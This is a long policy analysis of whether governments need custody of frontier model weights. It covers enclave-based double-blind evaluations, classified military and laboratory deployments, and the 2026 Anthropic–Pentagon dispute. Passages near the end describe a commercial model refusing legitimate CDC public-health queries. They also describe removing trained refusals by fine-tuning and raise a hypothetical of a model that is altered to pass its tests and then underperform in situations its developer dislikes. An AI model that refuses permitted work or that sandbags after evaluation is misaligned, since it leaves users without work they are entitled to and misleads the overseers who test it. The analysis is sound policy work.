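Agencies other than CAISI, the American government's main testing body, hold most of the government's secrets. In November 2024 CAISI's predecessor set up a group of experts from other agencies, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the founding members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies took part. The agencies develop and run tests together on nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and conventional military dangers, and contribute knowledge and technical infrastructure.

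Public accounts differ on how firmly CAISI's agreements with developers provide for classified testing. NIST says only that they "support" it, while Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that the models "will be tested" in classified environments. Neither source names a network or an operator. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026), a brief item on an investment website, reports that the National Cyber Director has told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. If so, those details will probably remain unpublished.

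The number of agencies matters because a weapons laboratory and the NSA keep their secrets on separate machines. If every agency in TRAINS wanted the model on its own network, a single round of tests could create more than ten extra copies. Agencies that took turns at one accredited site would need only one extra copy, but each would have to trust the site with its test questions.

Developers do not rule out running their models on government machines. OpenAI agreed to deploy its o1 model or a close relative on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with Microsoft's help, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. This would put a closed model inside a weapons laboratory, although scientists were to use it in their work rather than test its safety.

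### How an enclave protects both sides

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step how to run a test on a model inside an enclave. Google and several partners have used this procedure, and other systems follow much the same order.

1. **Preparation.** The developer encrypts the weights and the government encrypts its tests. Each side keeps its own key.
2. **Isolation.** One side starts the enclave on a server with suitable chips. The processor creates a new key and encrypts everything that the enclave keeps in main memory. The cloud company's own software can't read that key.
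3. **Attestation.** As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its fingerprint. The processor signs the fingerprints with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Each side includes a fresh random number in its request, so that nobody can answer with an old report, and compares the fingerprints with those it expects.
4. **Release of keys.** If everything matches, each side lets its material into the enclave. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the developer's half of this step: the key that decrypts the weights leaves the developer only after the check. Nvidia's graphics chips likewise hold back their session keys until attestation succeeds, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains.
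5. **Execution.** The enclave runs only code that both sides have approved.
6. **Export.** The agreed result goes to one side or to both. The enclave then shuts down and its memory key disappears.

A fingerprint identifies a program but doesn't show what it does. The two sides therefore need source code they can inspect and rebuild into exactly the same file. Otherwise, approved software might secretly send the test questions to the developer.

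Splitting the key that decrypts the weights could add protection. The developer generates a random string of bits as long as the key and combines the two bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. It keeps the random string and gives the result to the government. Neither string alone reveals anything about the key, but combining them in the same way restores it. If the strings are combined only inside an attested enclave, the government can store the encrypted weights between tests without being able to run the model alone.

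Approving code is harder when the tests are secret, because a program that marks answers about weapon design may contain the design. Trask and colleagues suggest that each side black out the sensitive parts of its code while the enclave guarantees that those parts call only functions from an approved list. The list can include a function that multiplies two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection. The government could also show the full code to developer employees with security clearances. OpenAI has such researchers, according to Engadget.

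### What the pilots achieved

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early trial in 2024 in which the British institute took part with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for joint work on private data. The partners used one Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Claude, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tests. The session lasted 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though everyone was on the same call.

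In the 2026 pilot, two evaluators tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a light commercial model, without seeing its weights, and Google could not see their prompts or the model's answers. AVERI, an auditing institute, took unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), lists cybersecurity tests and evaluations involving government bodies as future uses.

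That pilot would not satisfy a weapons laboratory. Google's engineers could not rebuild the model's serving code from open components alone, so part of it stayed uninspected, and AVERI accepted this. Nobody outside Google could fully reproduce the enclave's operating system either. Google owned the model and the cloud, and it also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge all three weaknesses. The evaluators mainly wanted to keep their prompts out of future training data, and some trust in Google may be acceptable for that purpose, but it would hardly be acceptable for protecting a weapon design.

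CAISI is still at the research stage. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with OpenMined to study evaluations in which the model or the benchmark must stay confidential, partly for national-security reasons, according to NIST's *Announcement* (2026).

### Where an enclave can fail

In the design by Trask and colleagues, the side that hosts the enclave gains only the power to switch it off. But that side also has physical access to the machine, which researchers have exploited in an attack called TEE.fail, using a device placed on the connection between processor and memory. SecurityWeek reports that the attack works against the latest protections from Intel and AMD and also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand physical attacks.

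The party that doesn't host therefore bears the risk. An attack would expose the government's tests if the developer hosts, and the developer's weights if the government hosts, as its secrecy rules will usually require. In the second case, the developer has to trust the government not to carry out an attack, although its intelligence services probably could. The chip can't remove this danger, but guards, seals and a contract can reduce it.

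Some attacks need no access to the building. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, cites work that extracted a root secret from an AMD server chip using software alone. Ordinary programming mistakes can also make attacks possible. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) lists 28 issues, eight of them severe, from a review of WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service. One issue was that the system loaded settings after fingerprinting its software, so a malicious insider at Meta could have added harmful code without changing the fingerprint.

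Both sides must also trust the chip maker, as *Attestable Audits* (2025) points out. If the manufacturer leaked its signing keys or gave them to a government, whoever held the keys could make a fake enclave pass as genuine. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so an allied government may be less willing to trust them than the US government is.

Model size is another obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one H100, while a model with a trillion parameters needs eight or more chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt its own graphics memory or its direct links to other chips, so protected traffic between H100s must go through the host computer. Nvidia's next generation, which includes the B200, encrypts the links. Trask and colleagues name multi-server clusters as their next step, and the team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages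 between chips in such a cluster could leak information about the model.

The loss of speed looks like a less serious problem, at least on one chip. Trask and colleagues put it at under 5 per cent, though they take the figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and do not report a measurement of their own. They consider legal agreements and code review a bigger burden than computation.

### A temporary copy instead of custody

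If the test questions are secret, a copy of the weights has to be in an accredited facility while the test runs, but the government doesn't need to keep that copy or be able to run it without the developer's cooperation. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

Even with an enclave, classified tests still need an accredited facility. No pilot used classified tests, and encryption doesn't make it lawful to send Restricted Data to an ordinary data centre. An enclave would be more useful inside a secret network, where it would keep the government and its contractor from reading the weights. Developers have their own reasons to want this. Anthropic describes similar tools, which let only servers verified as trustworthy read the encrypted data, as one way to protect Claude's weights from theft.

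Until enclaves can run frontier models, a contractor-hosted copy is the practical choice, if the contractor deletes it after the tests. Deletion is hard to prove, because equipment that has held secrets rarely leaves a secret network and the developer's engineers may not be allowed in to check. Hurel and colleagues list access that persists after an evaluation as one of seven categories of risk, and time limits as one of the principles for controlling it. If the copy stays encrypted on disk and the developer supplies a key for each session, a forgotten backup can't be read once the keys are destroyed. The keys must still be kept from whoever runs the machines, which again requires an enclave or a trusted contractor.

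Fine-tuning on classified documents needs a stricter rule because the model may repeat them. The altered weights therefore become secret and can't go back to the developer. The government would have to destroy the weights after the test, or it would keep a permanent copy that nobody had agreed to.

| What is secret | Arrangement that can suffice | Custody? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the answer key | Remote access, with marking on a classified machine | No |
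| The questions, but a cleared contractor may handle them | Temporary contractor-hosted copy | No |
| The questions, even from the contractor | Enclave in an accredited network, once it can run frontier models | No |
| The same, and no adequate enclave exists | Temporary copy on the agency's own machines | Yes, until deletion |

The last row is the strongest case for custody in testing. An agency might have questions so sensitive that no company employee may see them, however well vetted. The NNSA's work with Amazon suggests that such cases are rare, since the NNSA guards nuclear secrets and now trusts a contractor's cloud with some of them. In such a case, an agency needs custody of the weights for days or weeks, on an isolated machine, and would have to ask again for the next model.

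An ally has fewer good options. Britain has its own nuclear secrets and would be unlikely to send them to an American classified network to test an American model, so the weights would have to be moved to an accredited British machine. The developer, and perhaps the US government, would have to agree. An enclave would make agreement easier because the British host could not read the weights. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*, a call for information, describes a joint research programme by the science ministry, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre on computing that protects both model weights and sensitive data.

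## Do military and intelligence users need the weights on their own machines?

For most of their work, analysts and soldiers can use a model on a cloud company's machines inside a classified network, so the government does not need custody of the weights. They use the model every day, so the copy has to stay where their classified data is kept, unlike a tester's copy, which can be deleted once the results are in. The clearest exception is a unit that may lose contact with every data centre and so needs the weights on its own machines.

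### What daily use requires

The Pentagon says little about how it uses frontier models. According to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has suggested that they help process more intelligence than human analysts could and predict what may happen in a conflict and what the forces will need. The Decoder also mentions their use in analyzing targets in Iran. This work calls for secrecy, a model that runs without the internet and sometimes without any network, capacity that remains available in a crisis, and a way to adapt the model to classified data.

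An analyst's questions can reveal as much as a tester's, such as which ship she is following. Analysts therefore can't use the developer's ordinary servers, but a separate installation may be enough. In *SandiaAI chat*, Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, describes setting up its own instance of ChatGPT in its own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud so that staff could ask sensitive but unclassified questions. Sandia did not need to hold the weights for this. A copy hosted by a contractor inside an accredited network serves the same purpose for secret questions.

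A network cut off from the internet still has its own long-distance lines and data centres, so one copy of a model can serve analysts at many bases. A contractor can also host that copy, though support is slower because new versions and repairs have to pass through a controlled transfer and the engineers who install them need security clearances.

Guaranteed capacity depends far more on having chips than on holding weights. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards 2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, had 1.7 million users by the summer of 2026. If 1 per cent of them, or 17,000 people, each had a 10,000-token conversation open at once, the conversations would fill about 60 TB. This assumes 352 kilobytes per token, the figure ApX lists for Mistral Large 3, and other models differ. Holding the conversations in memory would take more than 300 B200 chips, while eight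 can hold the weights of a model with a trillion parameters.

A contract that reserves chips for the military can meet this need. A classified data centre helps because civilian customers can't use it, but agencies will still compete with one another for the machines, so somebody in government has to decide in advance whose queries go first.

Users can adapt a model to classified material without changing its weights. In a method called retrieval, software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. The search can skip any document the user is not allowed to read, which upholds the rule that people see only what their work requires.

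Fine-tuning on classified documents is a bigger step, because the resulting weights become secret too. The Decoder, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes Pentagon plans for secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. At the time of the report, models could process such data but could not be trained on it. The Pentagon would own the data, company staff would need clearances to see it, and the first trials would use unclassified material.

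Whoever owns the data does not necessarily own the weights trained on it. Training a model on secret documents would also weaken the limits on who can see which secrets, because a user might get the model to repeat a document he is not authorized to see.

Low-rank adaptation, a common technique, could keep the secret part in a separate file because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a *d* × *k* matrix of weights *W*, the add-on consists of two matrices, *B* (*d* × *r*) and *A* (*r* × *k*), where *r* is much smaller than *d* and *k*. The model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*, so training sets *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. If *d* and *k* are both 8,192 and *r* is 16, the add-on has 262,144 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the 67 million in the original matrix.

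The government could keep the add-on as a separate secret file, and the contractor could load it only for users with the right clearance. But an add-on fits only the version of the model it was trained with, so the government would have to retrain and retest it after every update. All of this can happen on a contractor's machines in an accredited network. The government needs the developer's permission to fine-tune and cleared people to do it, but it does not need to run the model independently.

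### A cloud company's copy in a classified network

The Pentagon grades cloud services into "impact levels" by the sensitivity of the information they may handle. Levels 2, 4 and 5 cover unclassified information, from material fit for public release to sensitive data in military systems. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist. Level 6 covers classified information up to secret, one grade below top secret. News reports also mention a level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

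To offer a model at level 6, a cloud company needs machines in a facility approved for classified work, with a connection to the military's secret network and none to the internet. It also needs cleared staff and the Pentagon's approval. The developer supplies the weights and the serving software. An analyst's question travels over the secret network to the company's machines, and the answer comes back the same way. The developer sees neither, unless its own cleared employees work on the system.

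Claude reached the military's classified networks through Amazon. In February 2026 it was the only frontier model there, and a defence official told Defense One this was because it was the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest part of the Pentagon's joint cloud programme. Anthropic already trained its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, while Google ran Gemini on its own cloud and OpenAI worked mainly with Microsoft. Some users reached Claude through Maven, an analysis and targeting system built by the software company Palantir, so Anthropic, Amazon and Palantir all took part in answering their questions.

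The Pentagon has since changed suppliers after a dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses. Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September 2026, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. His comparison is weak evidence about the models because he was defending his own decision, but the switch shows that the Pentagon can replace one contractor-hosted model with another without owning either.

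The replacements come from a wider programme. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, to put their AI on classified networks at levels 6 and 7. Oracle joined a few hours later. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 8 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) quotes the official aim of an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier.

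Not all eight firms offer a frontier model. Several mainly supply computers, and one mainly makes chips. Reflection, which DW describes as a start-up making open-source AI, had not released any model by 6 July, when Senator Warren (2026) asked the defence secretary why he had chosen it. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the firms had not yet finalised their contracts, and the announcements gave no dates or sums.

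Some reports also confuse the classified networks with GenAI.mil. Washington Technology expected the new tools to arrive through that platform, but at the end of June the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, was still only considering extending it to higher classification levels. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT joined the platform on 31 August for unclassified work. GenAI.mil's large user numbers therefore don't show how many people use a model on secret data.

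Warren complained that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing about the contracts beyond permission for any "lawful operational use". Outsiders can't tell whether the other seven firms let the government copy, keep or retrain their models. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) describes some of OpenAI's terms as they stood at the beginning of March. Under those terms, the model runs only in the cloud. OpenAI operates the safety filters and may update them, and its cleared engineers help the government use the system. The company does not supply a version without safety training or put models on "edge devices", meaning equipment in the field. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. These terms may have changed since then, and Warren asked whether they survived into the May agreement.

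In this arrangement, the government controls the network around the model and decides who may log in, but it does not have custody of the weights. The contractor's staff run the machines, and the service depends on the developer's permission. OpenAI's terms involve the developer even more closely, because its filters are part of the system. Relying on the contractor and developer matters little for secrecy, isolation from the internet or reserved capacity. It matters if the developer objects to what the government is doing, which is a separate reason for wanting the weights.

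Intelligence agencies need more protection, but they do not obviously need a different arrangement, since Amazon already runs secure computing for them. Breaking Defense mentions reports that the NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. There is no public account of whose machines the model runs on, so the case isn't evidence for either arrangement.

### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

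Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the United States built its first atomic bombs, has a closed model on its own supercomputer, Venado. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put a reasoning model there, for users at Sandia and Lawrence Livermore as well. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), Venado had moved to a classified network by 28 August and was running o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable models. In an almost identical announcement, NNSA (2025) named only the "o-series".

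Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026, writes in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that OpenAI brought the weights there in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. The official announcements confirm the model, the machine and the year, but they do not mention briefcases. A forum post by van der Weij quotes Keating's passage without adding a second source, so his article is the only source for this detail.

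The story is plausible because Los Alamos keeps its computers off the internet and a portable drive can hold even a very large model. OpenAI has never published o3's size, but it probably used briefcases and guards for security, not because the model took up that much space. The date of Venado's move to the secure network is less certain. Vox puts it in August, but in its announcement of 28 August the laboratory said only that the move had happened earlier that year.

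Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each combining a processor with an accelerator. If one running copy of o3 took up 32 chips, the machine would have room for 80 copies. The laboratories use the model to study how plutonium ages and to study biological threats, but they also need the machine for other work, such as simulating how a weapon behaves under stress. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said that demand for the chatbot was overwhelming from the start and that he was surprised at how quickly people came to depend on it.

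In this arrangement, staff at Sandia and Livermore, which are hundreds of kilometres apart, use the copy at Los Alamos instead of having their own. This is in effect remote access, with a government laboratory as the host. It lets three laboratories share a model while the government adds only one holder of the weights.

Venado is a government machine, although a contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the NNSA. Triad works on the government's behalf and is not selling the use of a model, so it is reasonable to say that the government controls the machine. It is harder to say whether the government has custody of o3, because the laboratory may need OpenAI's cooperation to run it.

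The public accounts do not reveal whether the weights file is encrypted at rest, who holds the keys, or whether the laboratory may make a second copy. Software on a closed network cannot check in with OpenAI's servers before it starts, but OpenAI could still have supplied a licence that expires, tied the key to particular chips, or left the passwords with its own or Microsoft's staff. If it did none of these, the laboratory can run the model for as long as the hardware lasts and has custody whatever the contract says. Venado is therefore probably a case of custody, and the nearest thing to a public example for a closed frontier model.

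The contract may still restrict what the laboratory does with its copy. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promises a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security and consultations with OpenAI researchers who hold security clearances, but it does not specify who may veto a use.

It is just as unclear whether the model on Venado has been updated. Neither the laboratory's announcement nor Vox mentions a successor to o3. Meanwhile, Maven's users, whose models ran on a contractor's machines, had moved to newer ones. If Venado still runs the o3 of 2025, holding the weights has caused its users to miss more than a year of progress.

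The laboratory's need for a government machine may also have been temporary. In 2025 the NNSA had not yet approved a cloud for its weapons data, so a government machine was the obvious place for the model. An agency starting the same project today could consider Amazon's cloud first. To justify a government machine, it would have to show that some of its data is not allowed in that cloud, or that the model has to run on the same machine as its simulations.

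### When communications fail

A ship keeping radio silence can't use a model in a distant data centre, and neither can a headquarters after an enemy has jammed its satellite links and cut its cables. Contracts and reserved capacity can't help them. They need a copy of the model on board or on site, installed before the connection fails.

These users can run only models that fit on hardware they can carry and power. The table combines Mistral Large 4's hardware needs with a calculation that a billion weights take half a gigabyte at four bits each.

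| Where the users are | Hardware they might have | What could run on it |
|---|---|---|
| On foot | Laptop with 16 GB of memory | A model with 8 to 14 billion parameters (4 to 7 GB at four bits) |
| In a vehicle or small command post | One desktop computer with 512 GB | Large 4, heavily compressed, at about 15 tokens a second |
| On a large ship or in a bunker | Server with eight B200 chips | Large 4 at one byte per weight, for many users |

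The server in the last row draws around 14 kilowatts at full load, which a warship can supply but a patrol can't. The desktop would fit in a lorry, though 15 tokens a second is slow for more than one or two users.

Most tasks in the field probably do not need a frontier model. A small model can translate a captured letter, summarise radio traffic or find the right page in a repair manual, and specialised programs far smaller than a chatbot can pick out vehicles in drone footage. An army can test a small model on these tasks before deploying it. The work that gains most from a frontier model, such as comparing thousands of intelligence reports or planning a cyber operation, mostly happens at headquarters, where connections are better and staff can prepare in advance.

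Open-weight models can handle the small-model tasks. The government can download one, fine-tune it on its own manuals and install it anywhere. An enemy who captures the laptop gets a publicly available model and any secrets the fine-tuning added. The Pentagon seems to see a use for such models. Michael told CNBC that the May agreements include open-source suppliers, which he called a new effort for the department.

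A large headquarters or a submarine that has to do difficult analysis for weeks without a connection is a harder case, because it might need a local model close to the frontier. Large 4 or another open model could be good enough, and the government should test that before it asks a developer for a closed one. If open models aren't good enough, the unit needs a local copy of a closed model, which it could not get from OpenAI under the company's published terms. OpenAI refuses field deployment because it could allow use in autonomous lethal weapons. That is less of a concern in a fixed bunker with human analysts than on a drone, so the government might be able to negotiate a narrower exception.

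The government need not have full control of a local copy. A contractor could supply a sealed server and send its own cleared technicians with it, as defence firms do with other equipment. But a unit without outside communications must be able to restart the server by itself after a power cut. If each restart requires a new key from the developer, the server will fail when the unit depends on it. The unit must therefore hold the keys for at least as long as it may be isolated, and during that time the government has custody of the weights.

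### Who should own the machines

An agency that owns its hardware controls who has physical access to it and which jobs run first. It can run the model alongside data that it would never send to a company. Los Alamos, for example, stores some nuclear data on tapes away from any accessible network because they are so sensitive, and its staff are used to running machines for such material. Owning the hardware also avoids the risk that a cloud company will raise its prices partway through a project or decide that classified work is no longer profitable.

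Owning the machines is expensive, though. Vox reports that a supercomputer at Los Alamos can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that its useful life has fallen from five or six years to between three and five. A cloud company can spread such costs over more customers. When the laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to the secure network, some unclassified research projects that had been using it lost access. Largely for this reason, the laboratory planned two more computers, Mission and Vision, for the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

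The choice of chips also limits the choice of models. Developers write their serving software for the chips they use, and Defense One notes that moving a model to another environment can undo months of work. A government that bought Nvidia machines would be well placed to host OpenAI's models but would have more trouble with Gemini, which Google built on chips of its own design.

Contractor hosting suits an organisation that wants several models and expects to change them often. Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model from any supplier, because the leading developer changes from month to month. Cloud companies already have approved buildings, cleared staff and a business reason to offer new models. An agency that hosted several models itself would have to repeat the work done at Los Alamos for each developer.

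Contractors can't remove every delay. OpenAI announced in mid-June that ChatGPT would reach GenAI.mil in July, but it arrived on August 31 after months of security testing. Any new software needs a formal approval called an authority to operate, even on a government machine. The Pentagon is trying out AI agents that would do part of the paperwork.

Hosting is also a smaller obstacle to useful work than the debate about weights suggests. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of a programming interface and of a link to the office inbox. Holding the model's weights would not by itself fix either problem.

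A government can buy the machines without holding the weights. It could keep its own chips in its own building and let a cleared contractor run the developer's model on them and hold the keys. That would give the government the capacity and physical protection that make ownership attractive, and the developer would have less reason to refuse. This is usually the better arrangement for an agency with a reliable connection, unless some of its data is too sensitive even for cleared contractors.

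The answer may differ for American allies. Britain or France would want its own cleared citizens to run any model that handles its secrets, but the large cloud companies are American. A domestic contractor could meet the secrecy requirement by running the model on a machine in the ministry's own building. But the American developer would have to entrust its weights to that contractor, and it might prefer an American cloud company operating on the ally's soil. The ally might accept that for routine secret work, but it would probably insist on a domestic host for anything it also hides from the United States.

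## Does holding the weights protect a government from a developer that refuses?

A cloud company can run a closed model inside a classified network only while the developer permits it, so a government has to plan for a developer that objects to the government's actions. A copy of the weights on the government's own machines would prevent the developer from switching the model off, but it would not remove refusals trained into the model, permit uses the contract forbids, or supply the next version. The best evidence comes from the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The dispute was over contract terms, but the court cases revealed much about what a developer can do to a model after delivering it.

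### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

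The Pentagon did not object to these limits at first. After 18 months of vetting, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

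A military operation then made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's part in it while talking to a software supplier. Press reports that Anthropic placed in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

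Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

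The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth issued formal designations on 3 March under two procurement statutes. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company's products on Pentagon work, though they could still use Claude for other customers, according to the April court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

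### The case for each side

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their officials should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to the two limits, but the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get one. A commander under attack can't wait for a company's approval. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for a think tank close to the Trump administration, points to the operational uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. This argument doesn't depend on the supplier having bad motives, because planners can't rely on a system if they don't know whether it will work in a given situation.

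Anthropic argued from its knowledge of the model. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables practices that existing law was not written to address. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the appeals court in May that the government could choose not to buy the model.

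Anthropic's argument about weapons is technical, and the Pentagon could check it by testing. If Claude is bad at choosing targets, it will be just as bad on a government computer. The argument about surveillance is political. Anthropic wanted its contract to cover a gap that it believed Congress had left in the law, and the Pentagon replied that companies should not fill such gaps. Holding the weights would settle neither dispute, though it would remove the developer as a check on how the government uses the model.

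### Switching off a running model

The Pentagon's whole analysis of the risk was a four-page memorandum of 2 March, in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Customers who use a model on the developer's own servers do run that risk. But Anthropic delivers Claude Gov to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and from then on it can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The company told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* reports.

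Anthropic's executives made these statements and had an obvious interest in doing so. But the Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems and were well placed to contradict them, and the government offered no evidence that the statements were wrong. On 17 March Michael still declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, also says that the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

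An isolated copy on a contractor's machines therefore already prevents the developer from switching the model off remotely. The Pentagon may have held some copies itself, since the California court describes Anthropic as providing the model either to the department or to a contractor. If it did, holding them did not prevent the dispute.

By Michael's account, some classified work still depended on Claude on 10 September, more than six months after Hegseth's announcement. This is only weak evidence that isolation would protect a government from a hostile developer, because Anthropic had offered an orderly handover and nobody has reported that it tried to cut the Pentagon off.

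A developer could still interfere with some isolated systems. Under its March terms, OpenAI could block requests through its own safety filters without changing the weights. An expiring licence or a key needed to restart the system would also give the developer control. And if the developer withdrew a cloud company's licence to host the model, the cloud company might shut the service down. Government custody of the weights would take that decision away from the cloud company. A contract could achieve nearly the same result by letting the cloud company run any delivered version until the government has replaced it.

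### Refusals trained into the weights

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of requests it should decline. The resulting behavior is spread across the weights, so there is no list of forbidden tasks that an operator could delete. A copy on a government machine will therefore refuse whatever the same model refuses on the developer's servers.

In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public-health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work, and the California court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome. A public-health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but a model trained for the public may refuse such questions anyway. Holding the commercial version's weights would not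 have helped, because the CDC needed a different version or different settings. Developers can supply these, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, a product made for government users.

If the developer won't help, the government has to retrain the model. Open refusals may not be hard to remove, as the fine-tuning experiments cited by Casper and colleagues suggest. But fine-tuning needs more memory than running the model. A common rule of thumb for updating every weight is 16 bytes per weight, which covers the weight itself, its gradient and the running averages that the training program keeps. For a model the size of Mistral Large 4, with 1.05 trillion weights, the calculation is:

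1.05 × 10¹² weights × 16 bytes = 16.8 TB

Training all the weights would fill 88 B200 chips, compared with at least six to run the model at one byte per weight. Low-rank adaptation needs far fewer than 88 because it trains only a small add-on. Eleven chips could hold the original weights at two bytes each, and the add-on and training text would need some more. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, but a large defence ministry could probably afford either method.

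Finding the people and checking the result would be harder than buying the chips. The ministry would need engineers who know how to retrain a large model and are willing to do this work. They would have to check that the retrained model had not lost other skills, or forms of caution that the military wants to keep, and repeat the retraining and the checks for every new version. Removing a refusal also doesn't give the model new abilities, so a model that no longer declines to choose targets may still choose the wrong ones.

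The government would also need the legal right to retrain the model, and a developer that trained its model to refuse a task is unlikely to sell the right to undo that training. This is less of a problem with open-weight models, whose licences often allow modification.

All of this assumes the model refuses openly. After dropping its claim about a remote switch, the government argued that Anthropic might "surreptitiously" alter a future version before delivering it. Such a model could pass its tests and then fail or perform badly in situations its developer disapproved of.

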